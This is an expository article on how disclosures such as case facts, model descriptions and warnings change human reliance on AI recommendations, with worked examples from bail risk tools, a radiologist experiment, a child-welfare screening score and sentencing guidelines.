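# How the Information Given to Human Decision-Makers Changes Their Reliance on AI Recommendations

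## AI recommendations, human decisions and how reliance is measured

In many courts, hospitals and public agencies, software produces a recommendation and a person, the decision-maker, has the final say. A judge sees a score for a defendant's chance of re-arrest, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and a caseworker sees a rating of how urgently a family needs a visit. Reliance is how far the decision-maker's final decision moves towards the recommendation, or agrees with it.

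Decision-makers seldom receive an AI recommendation alone. They may also see the facts of the case, other judges' sentences, the outcomes of past cases, a description of the model or a warning about its limits. All such information counts as disclosure, and it can change reliance for better or worse. Much of the experimental work comes from criminal justice, where a bail hearing combines a recommendation, a human decision and disclosure.

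### A bail hearing

At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge sets the terms of the person's release before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which does. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied such hearings in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has never been sentenced to jail. The judge has his file and may hear from the prosecutor, the defence and the victim. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, judges typically also know something about the strength of the evidence and the defendant's family, work, housing and health.

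The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a free risk-scoring tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases. Four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) use it statewide. Its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about the current charge and past record. It scores the risk of failure to appear in court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

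Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research published the point tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For failure to appear, the man gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the recent missed court date. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed court date. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5. If he were 23, he would have 5 points and a score of 4. His 2 points for violence are fewer than the 4 needed to raise the violence flag.

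Local officials write a separate table or formula that turns the scores into a recommended action by matching them to release conditions. Dane County's version, the Decision-Making Framework, combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour on release, and recommends either "signature bond" or "cash bail". A judge can accept the scores as forecasts and still reject the recommended action, because the action also depends on a policy judgement about how much risk to accept.

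Suppose the formula recommends cash bail, but the judge has learned from the defence lawyer that the man missed his court date because he was in hospital. This is private information, meaning that it has predictive value but the PSA does not use it. The judge orders a signature bond instead. It is hard to establish whether this was a good use of the recommendation.

### COMPAS and the Broward County data

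Many experiments use a different tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), because a large set of its scores is public, along with the defendants' later criminal records. The data come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It gives separate scores for the risk of violence and the risk of failing to appear in court.

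Northpointe, later renamed Equivant (*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019), made COMPAS. The scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The categories include substance use, family, employment and living situation, according to a comparison by the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank. ProPublica reported that the company keeps the calculation secret, so a judge cannot check a COMPAS score line by line, as they can a PSA score.

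ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and searched court and jail records up to April 2016 for new arrests. For 7,214 people they had enough follow-up to compare the score with the next two years:

| COMPAS score | No new arrest | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 2,681 | 1,216 |
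| Medium or high (5–10) | 1,282 | 2,035 |

The base rate of re-arrest in this group is therefore 45%, and the score classified 65% of people correctly. (ProPublica's headline figure of 61% is the share of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest.) Error rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

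Experiments that use these records also inherit their faults. "Reoffending" means an arrest that led to a jail booking, so undetected crimes do not count. The reporters matched scores to records by name and date of birth, and they found errors in 3.75% of 400 randomly checked cases.

### What a disclosure can describe

Disclosures differ in their subject:

- the case, meaning facts about this defendant, including private information such as the hospital stay;
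- sentences, meaning what other judges imposed in other cases;
- outcomes, such as how often past defendants returned to court, or outcome feedback on what this one went on to do;
- the model, including which facts it takes into account (feature transparency), how its makers built it and how often it errs;
- the proper use of the recommendation, including warnings such as those that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required for COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis*.

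A single document can serve several of these purposes. The PSA's terms of use, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022), require each report to list the person's result on all nine factors next to the three scores. That list gives judges information about both the defendant and the model. Instructions on use can also encourage judges both to look beyond a recommendation and to follow it. Under a local release matrix published by California Courts (2024) and built around another tool, judges should consider the severity of the charge, the accounts of lawyers and victims, and the person's work and family. They should also limit departures from the presumed release level, because exceptions could otherwise overwhelm the rule.

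### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. Agreement can overstate reliance because many decisions would have matched without the recommendation. In Dane County, researchers gave the judge the PSA scores and recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withheld them in the rest. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not. Providing the scores and recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

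Switching isolates the recommendation's influence more directly. Participants decide, see the recommendation, and decide again. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which they change to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this kind of procedure, in which participants make a first decision before seeing the advice.

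For numerical estimates the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first puts the risk of re-arrest at 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 55% has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, explain why this weight is more informative than the distance between the final estimate and the advice. If two people see advice of 70% and both settle on 65%, that distance is the same, but the weight is about 0.17 for the person who began at 64% and 0.9 for the person who began at 20%.

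The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, small changes in either estimate can change the result a lot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use absolute distances, so their version doesn't show whether someone moved toward the advice or away from it. Someone who drops from 40% to 25% after seeing the 70% recommendation scores 0.5 on their version and −0.5 on the one above.

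Asking for a first estimate may also change the behaviour under study. In experiments on apartment prices, participants who could see the model's workings corrected its mistakes better if they had first made their own estimates. The researchers suggest that the early estimate helped people notice unusual apartments before the details of the model overwhelmed them. Most courtrooms don't ask for a first estimate, so two-stage experiments may slightly overstate how well decision-makers there correct a model's mistakes.

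### Less reliance is not better reliance

All three measures count movement towards the AI, whether or not the AI is right. Appropriate reliance means following the recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires counting these two outcomes separately.

Imagine a person who at first disagrees with the AI in 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 60 of them and wrong in 40, which makes the person's first answer right in those 40. Now add a warning that the AI makes mistakes:

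| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is right (of 60) | 45 | 30 |
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong (of 40) | 20 | 10 |
| Switches in total | 65 | 40 |
| Correct final decisions | 65 | 60 |

Without the warning, the person accepts 45 good recommendations and rejects 20 bad ones, making 65 correct decisions. With the warning, the person accepts 30 good recommendations and rejects 30 bad ones, making 60 correct decisions. The warning therefore halves the number of bad recommendations accepted but reduces the number of correct decisions by five. Accepting every recommendation would also give 60 correct decisions.

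Acceptance of good advice fell from 75% to 50%, and acceptance of bad advice fell from 50% to 25%. The gap stayed at 25 points, so the person became more reluctant to accept advice but no better at telling good from bad. This reluctance helps when the AI is wrong in most of the disagreements. If it had been right in 40 and wrong in 60, the same change in rates would have raised the number of correct decisions from 60 to 65. A fall in reliance alone therefore doesn't show whether a warning improved decisions.

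Researchers have studied over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) more than under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. A study that measured only over-reliance would have reported the warning above as a success. The experiments also defined appropriate reliance differently. Ten counted any correct final decision, even when the person and the AI had agreed from the start. Another ten looked only at cases where one was right and the other wrong, as the table does, so percentages from the two groups can't be compared.

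Even a full count of correct decisions treats needless cash bail and a crime committed on release as equally bad. A court may not, so Ben-Michael and colleagues give the two errors different weights. A probability is also neither right nor wrong in a single case. If the AI estimates a 30% risk that a defendant will be arrested again, and he is, the estimate may still have been sound. Researchers therefore have to measure the error of risk scores over many cases, or first turn each score into a yes-or-no prediction, which discards some of its information.

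### Outcomes that nobody observes

Checking whether the AI was right requires knowing what would have happened. In bail cases, this is unknown for many defendants because of the judge's own decision. The records show whether a released defendant was arrested again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It makes a harsh judge hard to fault, because the records don't show which defendants were wrongly detained.

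The Broward records only partly avoid this problem. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) used them for a series of bail experiments in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have committed crimes on bail. For these defendants, the data cover the two years after they left custody, which the researchers call an imperfect proxy. In experiments with these records, "the AI was right" therefore means that its prediction matched the later police record.

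A randomised field experiment can recover part of the missing information. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 arrestees get a signature bond and stay out of trouble without the recommendation, and 57 do with it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so on average the same number in each would stay out of trouble if given a signature bond. With the recommendation, three fewer of these people got one, so three more must have received cash bail that they did not need. The experiment can therefore measure the change in the number of such mistakes, though not the total.

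Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this result and apply it to interim data from Dane County, where the recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They assume that arrestees do not learn whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might directly change their behavior. They also define a correct decision by what the arrestee would do if released on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even someone who would also offend after paying bail.

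### Lay participants and professionals

Field experiments with judges are rare, and most of the evidence on disclosures comes from vignette experiments, in which participants decide short written cases whose details the researchers vary at random. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay people as participants, mostly workers from online platforms. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI.

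Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used a typical design. They drew 50 defendants from the Broward data and described each in a few lines covering sex, age, the charge and its degree, adult convictions, and juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges. Participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years and rated their confidence. They then saw a computer program's prediction, along with a statement that the program was correct for 68% of defendants, and answered again. For the program, the researchers trained their own model on the same data instead of using COMPAS, because exactly what a COMPAS score represents is not public.

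They preferred lay people to judges because judges differ in ways that could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. Some judges already use such tools and others do not, and they come from courts with different habits and different views about jail. Lay participants bring fewer of these differences, and random assignment spreads the rest across the groups. The argument is sound but limited, since randomly assigning judges would deal with much of the same problem. The bigger obstacle to using judges is that there are few of them and they have little time.

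A vignette experiment can show that one piece of information changed participants' answers, with everything else held constant, and it lets researchers score those answers against a record. It provides much weaker evidence of how large the change would be in court. Participants in this study only made predictions, whereas a judge must also decide whether to release the defendant. The researchers left out that decision because lay attitudes to crime vary so much. Crowdworkers also don't face an appeal or see the defendant in person, and the few lines of text they read omit nearly everything a defence lawyer would bring up. They might rely on the score more than judges do because they have so little other information, or less because a judge with thirty hearings in a morning has less time to question it. A ten-point effect among crowdworkers is evidence of the direction of the effect in court,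 and that evidence is stronger where a field experiment with judges finds an effect in the same direction.

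## Case details that the AI does not have

A judge who learns that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital knows a fact that the PSA does not use. The judge could keep to the score, disregard it or settle somewhere in between. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how far the judge's estimate should move, then compare people's actual answers with that benchmark.

### A benchmark for combining evidence

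Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more often the evidence appears when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 20% of defendants miss their next hearing. The judge has evidence about one defendant that is three times as common among people who miss the hearing as among people who attend. This evidence raises the odds that the defendant will miss the hearing from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. The AI then gives the defendant a high score, which is four times as common among people who miss the hearing as among people who attend. If the judge also multiplies the odds by 4, they rise to 3, a probability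 of 75%.

Multiplying by the full 4 is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. This means that among defendants who go on to do the same thing, those with the judge's evidence against them are no more likely than the others to have high scores. Suppose the judge is worried mainly about a missed court date last year, and the AI's score is high mainly for the same reason. The judge has already counted the missed date, so the score adds only what its other inputs contribute. If the score's ratio therefore falls from 4 to 1.5, the odds are 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, a probability of about 53%. A judge who answers 75% has counted the missed date twice, a mistake called signal dependence neglect.

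Decision-makers are less likely to double count private information, but it can still relate to something the model counted. The man's hospital stay explains the missed court date that gave him 2 of his 4 points for failure to appear, so it is mainly a reason to discount those 2 points.

Someone who followed Bayes' rule and understood the AI correctly would never do worse, on average, with a recommendation than without one. A worthless recommendation would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged. If people's accuracy falls when they see a recommendation, they have either combined the evidence wrongly or misjudged what the AI's output means.

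### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran this comparison with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's health system. The experiment used a two-by-two design in which radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

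The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It was private information because the AI used only the image. The history can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. It gave a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients, and learned that it used only the X-ray. They also had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

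The researchers used three versions of the procedure:

- 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients once, 15 in each condition.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

In the versions with repeated patients, the same radiologist judged the same X-ray with and without the AI. The researchers needed this comparison to study how people combined the evidence.

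Accuracy was difficult to judge because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Even when one exists, whether a patient gets it often depends on what the radiologist reported, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital to assess every patient from the X-ray and the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that standard, so a radiologist who gave a probability of 30% for a condition counted as present was 0.7 away from it.

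The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The table gives the average effects, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Distance from the AI's prediction | Distance from the diagnostic standard | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with X-ray only | 0.212 | 0.226 | 154 |
| Effect of AI predictions | −0.040 (0.003) | +0.003 (0.004) | +5.9 (2.3) |
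| Effect of clinical history | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.009 (0.004) | +8.1 (2.5) |
| Additional effect of having both | +0.002 (0.003) | +0.001 (0.005) | −1.2 (3.5) |

The radiologists responded to the AI by moving about 18% closer to its predictions, but they became no more accurate, even though CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of them. On the usual scale for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, CheXpert scored 0.85. Statistically combining its prediction with the radiologist's own raised the score to 0.88, so the radiologists could have gained accuracy by using both.

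Clinical history brought radiologists 4% closer to the standard, a small improvement that depends on the standard used. The Mount Sinai specialists had also seen the history, so radiologists who saw it were more likely to match them. The researchers also built a standard from the assessments of participants who had seen only the X-ray. Against that standard, history made no measurable difference (+0.003, standard error 0.004), and the AI made radiologists worse by 0.019. The X-ray-only standard has the opposite flaw, because a correct diagnosis that depends on the history earns no credit under it. But history also had no clear effect (−0.004, standard error 0.004) when the researchers kept only the cases in which the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%. The experiment's evidence that clinical history helps is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

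The AI's lead over the radiologists also depends on the standard they are judged against. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' assessments as the standard, CheXpert beat fewer than half of the radiologists.

### When the AI's predictions helped

The average effect was nearly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability brought radiologists closer to the standard when it was below 20%, but made them less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who would otherwise have been confident that a condition was absent. Radiologists who followed Bayes' rule and understood the AI would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

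To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model with two weights to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio that the AI adds to what they already know (1.5 in the bail example). People can depart from this by giving the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence (b < d). They can also neglect the overlap and use the ratio that the AI's output would have by itself (4 in the bail example).

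The radiologists did both. The version of the model in which they neglected the overlap fitted their answers far better than the versions in which they allowed for it, and its estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

In the bail example, these weights shrink the AI's ratio of 4 to about 1.4 and change the judge's own odds from 0.75 to about 0.78, giving a final probability of 53%. That is the right answer, but only because the two mistakes happen to cancel. They don't cancel in general, because underweighting can make a change of mind smaller but can't reverse its direction. If the AI's score had really been mild evidence against a missed hearing, with an added ratio of 0.7, the right answer would have been 34%, but a judge with these weights would still have arrived at 53%.

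An AI's score can be evidence for a condition by itself but evidence against it when combined with other evidence. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it, which looks like a reason for concern. But the radiologist has seen a clear opacity on the X-ray and already puts the probability at 60%. If the AI usually gives much higher figures for X-rays like this one, 30% is reassuring, and the radiologist should go below 60%. A radiologist who neglects the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own compares 30% with 15% and raises their estimate instead. The radiologists in the study showed this pattern, on average raising their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although Bayes' rule would have lowered them.

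Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how neglecting the overlap would change the radiologist's estimate, and then measured the effect of the AI's predictions in each group:

| A radiologist who neglects the overlap would move | Share of assessments | Effect on distance from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| in the right direction, but no further than Bayes' rule requires | 25% | −0.095 |
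| in the right direction, but further than Bayes' rule requires | 52% | +0.032 |
| in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The average effect was close to zero because the gains in a quarter of the assessments roughly offset the losses in the rest.

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more may not help, even though they gave it only about a quarter of its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone never makes a decision worse than it would have been without the AI, provided that people weigh their own evidence correctly. The harm comes from neglecting the overlap between the radiologists' evidence and the AI's, and more trust would enlarge the mistaken changes of mind along with the correct ones. The radiologists neglected this overlap even though they all knew that the AI used the same X-ray, so telling them which inputs it used was not enough to prevent the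 problem.

This explanation warrants some caution because the researchers did not register the model in advance. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of the AI. The weights describe the radiologists as a group, but individual results varied, and 48% became more accurate with the AI. Offering a random subset a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely cause.

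### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If people are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own information, a hospital could have either the AI or a radiologist decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the cheapest way to handle each X-ray, given the AI's prediction. The AI could decide alone, or a radiologist could decide with or without seeing the prediction. The researchers priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated the AI as free. From the radiologists' own choices, they estimated that a false alarm counts half as much as a missed diagnosis.

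For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and should decide most of these without seeing the prediction. This is because seeing the prediction helps radiologists when the AI's probability is close to zero, but the AI alone does even better on those cases and costs nothing. When the probability is in the middle of the range, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing the prediction makes them worse. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, far more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

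The calculation considers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. In a hospital that used this system, radiologists might realize that they were seeing only the hard cases and adjust their judgements. In a bail hearing, the judge must decide, so cases cannot be left to the AI. A court could still use the other part of the result by withholding the score in the range where it tends to mislead.

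The results also come from one old model, CheXpert, which dates from 2019. The latest version of the paper is from August 2026, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had already reported the main findings. The set of cases that the AI should decide alone would be different for a more accurate model. If the AI used the clinical notes as well as the image, radiologists would also have less private information and could double count more easily.

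### What the AI adds and what misuse costs

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theory of when AI help improves decisions. They prove, for squared error and similar measures, that its effect has two parts:

improvement from AI help = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information is how much a perfect user's error would fall if they added the AI's output to what they already know. The loss from misuse depends on how far the person's actual decisions are from the perfect user's. AI help does harm when this loss exceeds the value of the information.

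An AI's accuracy alone shows little about how valuable its new information is. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their evidence is independent, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If the AI were equally accurate but only repeated the doctor's evidence, its flag would leave the probability at 6.5%.

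They measure this repetition with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their main model, the person knows how reliable the AI is but treats its output as independent. The following example applies their formulas with an overlap of two-thirds. It assumes the person's own evidence is as informative as their starting estimate and sets the person's average squared error without the AI at 100.

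| | AI with 40% as much information as the person | AI with as much information as the person |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the person alone | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the AI's new information | −2.6 | −9.1 |
| Cost of double counting | +4.5 | +5.4 |
| Error of the person with the AI | 101.9 | 96.3 |
| Error of the AI alone | 142.9 | 100 |

The weaker AI worsens the person's performance even though its output is informative. With the stronger AI, the person does better than either would alone.

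In this model, the AI always helps when the overlap is below one-half. Above one-half, it helps only if it is informative enough to make up for the double counting. Above three-quarters in this example, the person with the AI can never beat both the person alone and the AI alone. If the AI keeps improving while people keep double counting, the AI alone eventually does best.

These thresholds are hard to apply to a real court or hospital, because Amin and colleagues do not measure the overlap in one. Amin and colleagues also assume that people give the AI its full weight. The radiologists gave it about a quarter of that, which would have reduced the effect of double counting but also wasted much of the information the AI provided.

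### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what experienced workers do when a score is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the report gets a flag, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

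After the launch, the county found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, and found that most differences were small. The study covers only reports on which workers had a choice, 12,680 from before the launch and 10,946 from after it.

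The workers used the tool. Before its launch, they investigated 65% of the reports that deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 77%. For the other reports, the rate fell from 61% to 49%.

Workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. When it was too low, the odds that they would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as for reports with the same correct score and no error. They investigated reports that should have had a flag but didn't about as often as reports with a correct flag. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the investigated reports with scores that were too low had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services for the family or to the reopening of an earlier case.

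The workers could correct the scores because they had other sources of information. They had heard the call, and they could check the county's records, which still had the correct values for entries that the model had received as zeros. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read the records. Some of the information they used was private, such as the caller's account, and some was information that the model should have received correctly.

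The evidence is weaker for reports whose scores were too high. Workers investigated them slightly more often than other reports with the same correct score, and the investigations were no less likely to lead to services. But when the error produced a flag, workers seemed more inclined to investigate and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to anything. Only 41 reports had such a flag, which is too few to be sure. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from using what they knew.

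The study's main weakness is that the fault was not random. It affected some kinds of families more than others, and reports with scores that were too low may have been riskier in ways that the correct score also missed. Workers may have responded to that risk without noticing any error. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result still shows that workers were using something besides the displayed score, and the later outcomes suggest that it was useful. But those outcomes exist only for reports that workers chose to investigate, so the study cannot show how many dangerous cases they missed.

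### College advisers and what students told them

Advisers at Georgia State University got their private information from conversations with students. The university took part in a randomised trial of an advising programme in which software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers followed up. After four years, the 520 students in the programme had grades 0.16 points higher on average than the 517 students with ordinary advisers. By the sixth year their graduation rate was also higher. Of the eleven universities in the trial, only Georgia State saw significant benefits.

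In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advisers had contributed something that the software could not. Five advisers had logged 5,269 meetings, choosing from 20 possible actions, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to career counselling. The researchers' test, adapted from one that Alur and colleagues had devised for medical predictions, compares students who look the same in the data available to an algorithm. If an adviser's actions are still related to how these students later fare, the adviser may have known something missing from the data.

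Five kinds of action passed this test. The researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used such knowledge to target two out of three actions. The advisers' notes mention money problems, personal circumstances, career goals and student engagement, which an algorithm working from administrative records would not normally have.

Passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. Suppose students who are about to drop out tell their adviser, and the adviser sends them to counselling that does nothing. The adviser's choices would be related to dropping out, so they would pass the test without having helped anyone. Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone cannot settle whether the advisers' choices improved outcomes. They also had no record of the risk scores that the advisers had seen, so they could not show that an adviser overruled a particular score. The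 study supports the claim that advisers had and used private information, but it provides much less evidence about whether they combined it well with the software's warnings.

### When more case information helps

On average, a fuller case file can only help a decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule. If the decision-maker double counts information, whether the fuller file helps depends on whether the AI has already used the added facts.

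The formula of Amin and colleagues makes it possible to compare the two situations. Take a person and an AI with equally informative evidence and no facts in common, and set the average error of the person with the AI at 100. Now give the person new facts worth 30% of what they already know. If the AI lacks these facts, the error falls to 91. If the AI has already counted them, the error rises to 107, because the person now counts them twice. Without the AI, the same facts would have made the person more accurate. (The effect reverses once the overlap is already large, since the person's own evidence then improves by more than the added double counting costs.)

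A longer account of a defendant's missed court dates could therefore make a judge less accurate when the judge also sees a score that already includes them. Telling the judge why the defendant missed a date is more promising. In general, a court that wants to add to the case file should start with facts that the tool leaves out.

A fact must also predict the outcome among people with the same score. Many details in a defendant's file don't help a judge predict whether he will return to court. Courts can test a fact on past cases by checking whether, among defendants with the same score, it distinguishes those who missed their hearings from those who attended. This test covers only defendants whom judges released.

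A useful fact helps only if people weigh it properly, and they often don't. In their review of earlier research, Fogliato and colleagues report that managers who overruled pricing and stock-control software often made results worse. The exceptions included store managers who considered things the software ignored, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop. Schechtman and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

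Useful private information also doesn't help people use the AI better. In the radiology experiment, clinical history improved accuracy by about the same amount whether or not radiologists saw the AI's predictions, and it didn't measurably make those predictions more helpful.

Finally, people need time to use the information they receive. Clinical history added eight seconds to an assessment of about two and a half minutes, which a hospital can easily accommodate. The Allegheny records hold hundreds of items about each family, and the county introduced its score because workers found the records hard to use systematically. The workers who compensated for wrong scores had access to the records and the experience to know where to look. A judge with a few minutes for each hearing may get more from one line explaining a missed court date than from the complete file.

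## Information about sentences

Facts about a defendant help a judge predict what the defendant will do. After a conviction, the judge also has to choose a punishment, and may receive information about the punishment itself. Four kinds appear in courts and experiments, and they differ in how anyone could check them:

| What the decision-maker sees | Invented example | What could show that it is right |
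|---|---|---|
| A risk score tied to a sentencing guideline | "Low risk: alternative to prison recommended" | Later convictions can confirm the score, but not the recommended sentence |
| A sentence that an AI or another judge proposes | "Suspended sentence" | Nothing that anyone can observe |
| A prediction of the usual sentence | "Cases like this usually end in 6 to 9 months" | The sentence that the court goes on to impose |
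| The cost of a sentence | "Each year in prison costs $33,000" | Public accounts |

A proposed sentence can't turn out right or wrong in the way that a forecast of re-arrest can. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much the defendant's guilt, youth and future risk should count. Researchers can measure how much a proposed sentence changes a judge's decision, but to say whether the judge relied on it appropriately, they must first choose a goal for sentencing, such as less reoffending.

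### Risk scores in Virginia's guidelines

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups of offenders. If someone convicted of a drug, fraud or larceny offense scored below a cutoff, the guidelines recommended diversion, an alternative to jail or prison such as probation. If a sex offender scored above a cutoff, the guidelines raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. Judges still made the final decision for both groups.

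*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the effect of the recommendations by comparing people whose scores fell just above and just below a cutoff. These people have nearly the same risk but different recommendations, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the recommendation's influence. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports the difference in sentence length as 1.75 months (standard error 0.81), against an average sentence of 10.7 months. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be in jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

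However, judges often didn't follow the recommendations. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it, and judges seemed to use the scores less over the years.

Stevenson and Doleac compared the two years before the scores arrived with the two years after, using offenders who were not eligible for a score to account for other changes over the period. Across about 64,600 convictions, the chance of incarceration for nonviolent offenders changed by +1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.9), and the chance of a new felony conviction within three years changed by +0.8 points (standard error 0.5). Neither change is clearly different from zero, and neither is a decrease. Judges had shortened sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high scores, which left the total about the same. They did so despite explicit instructions that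 the tool was supposed to lower prison populations, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the journal version of the study, also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

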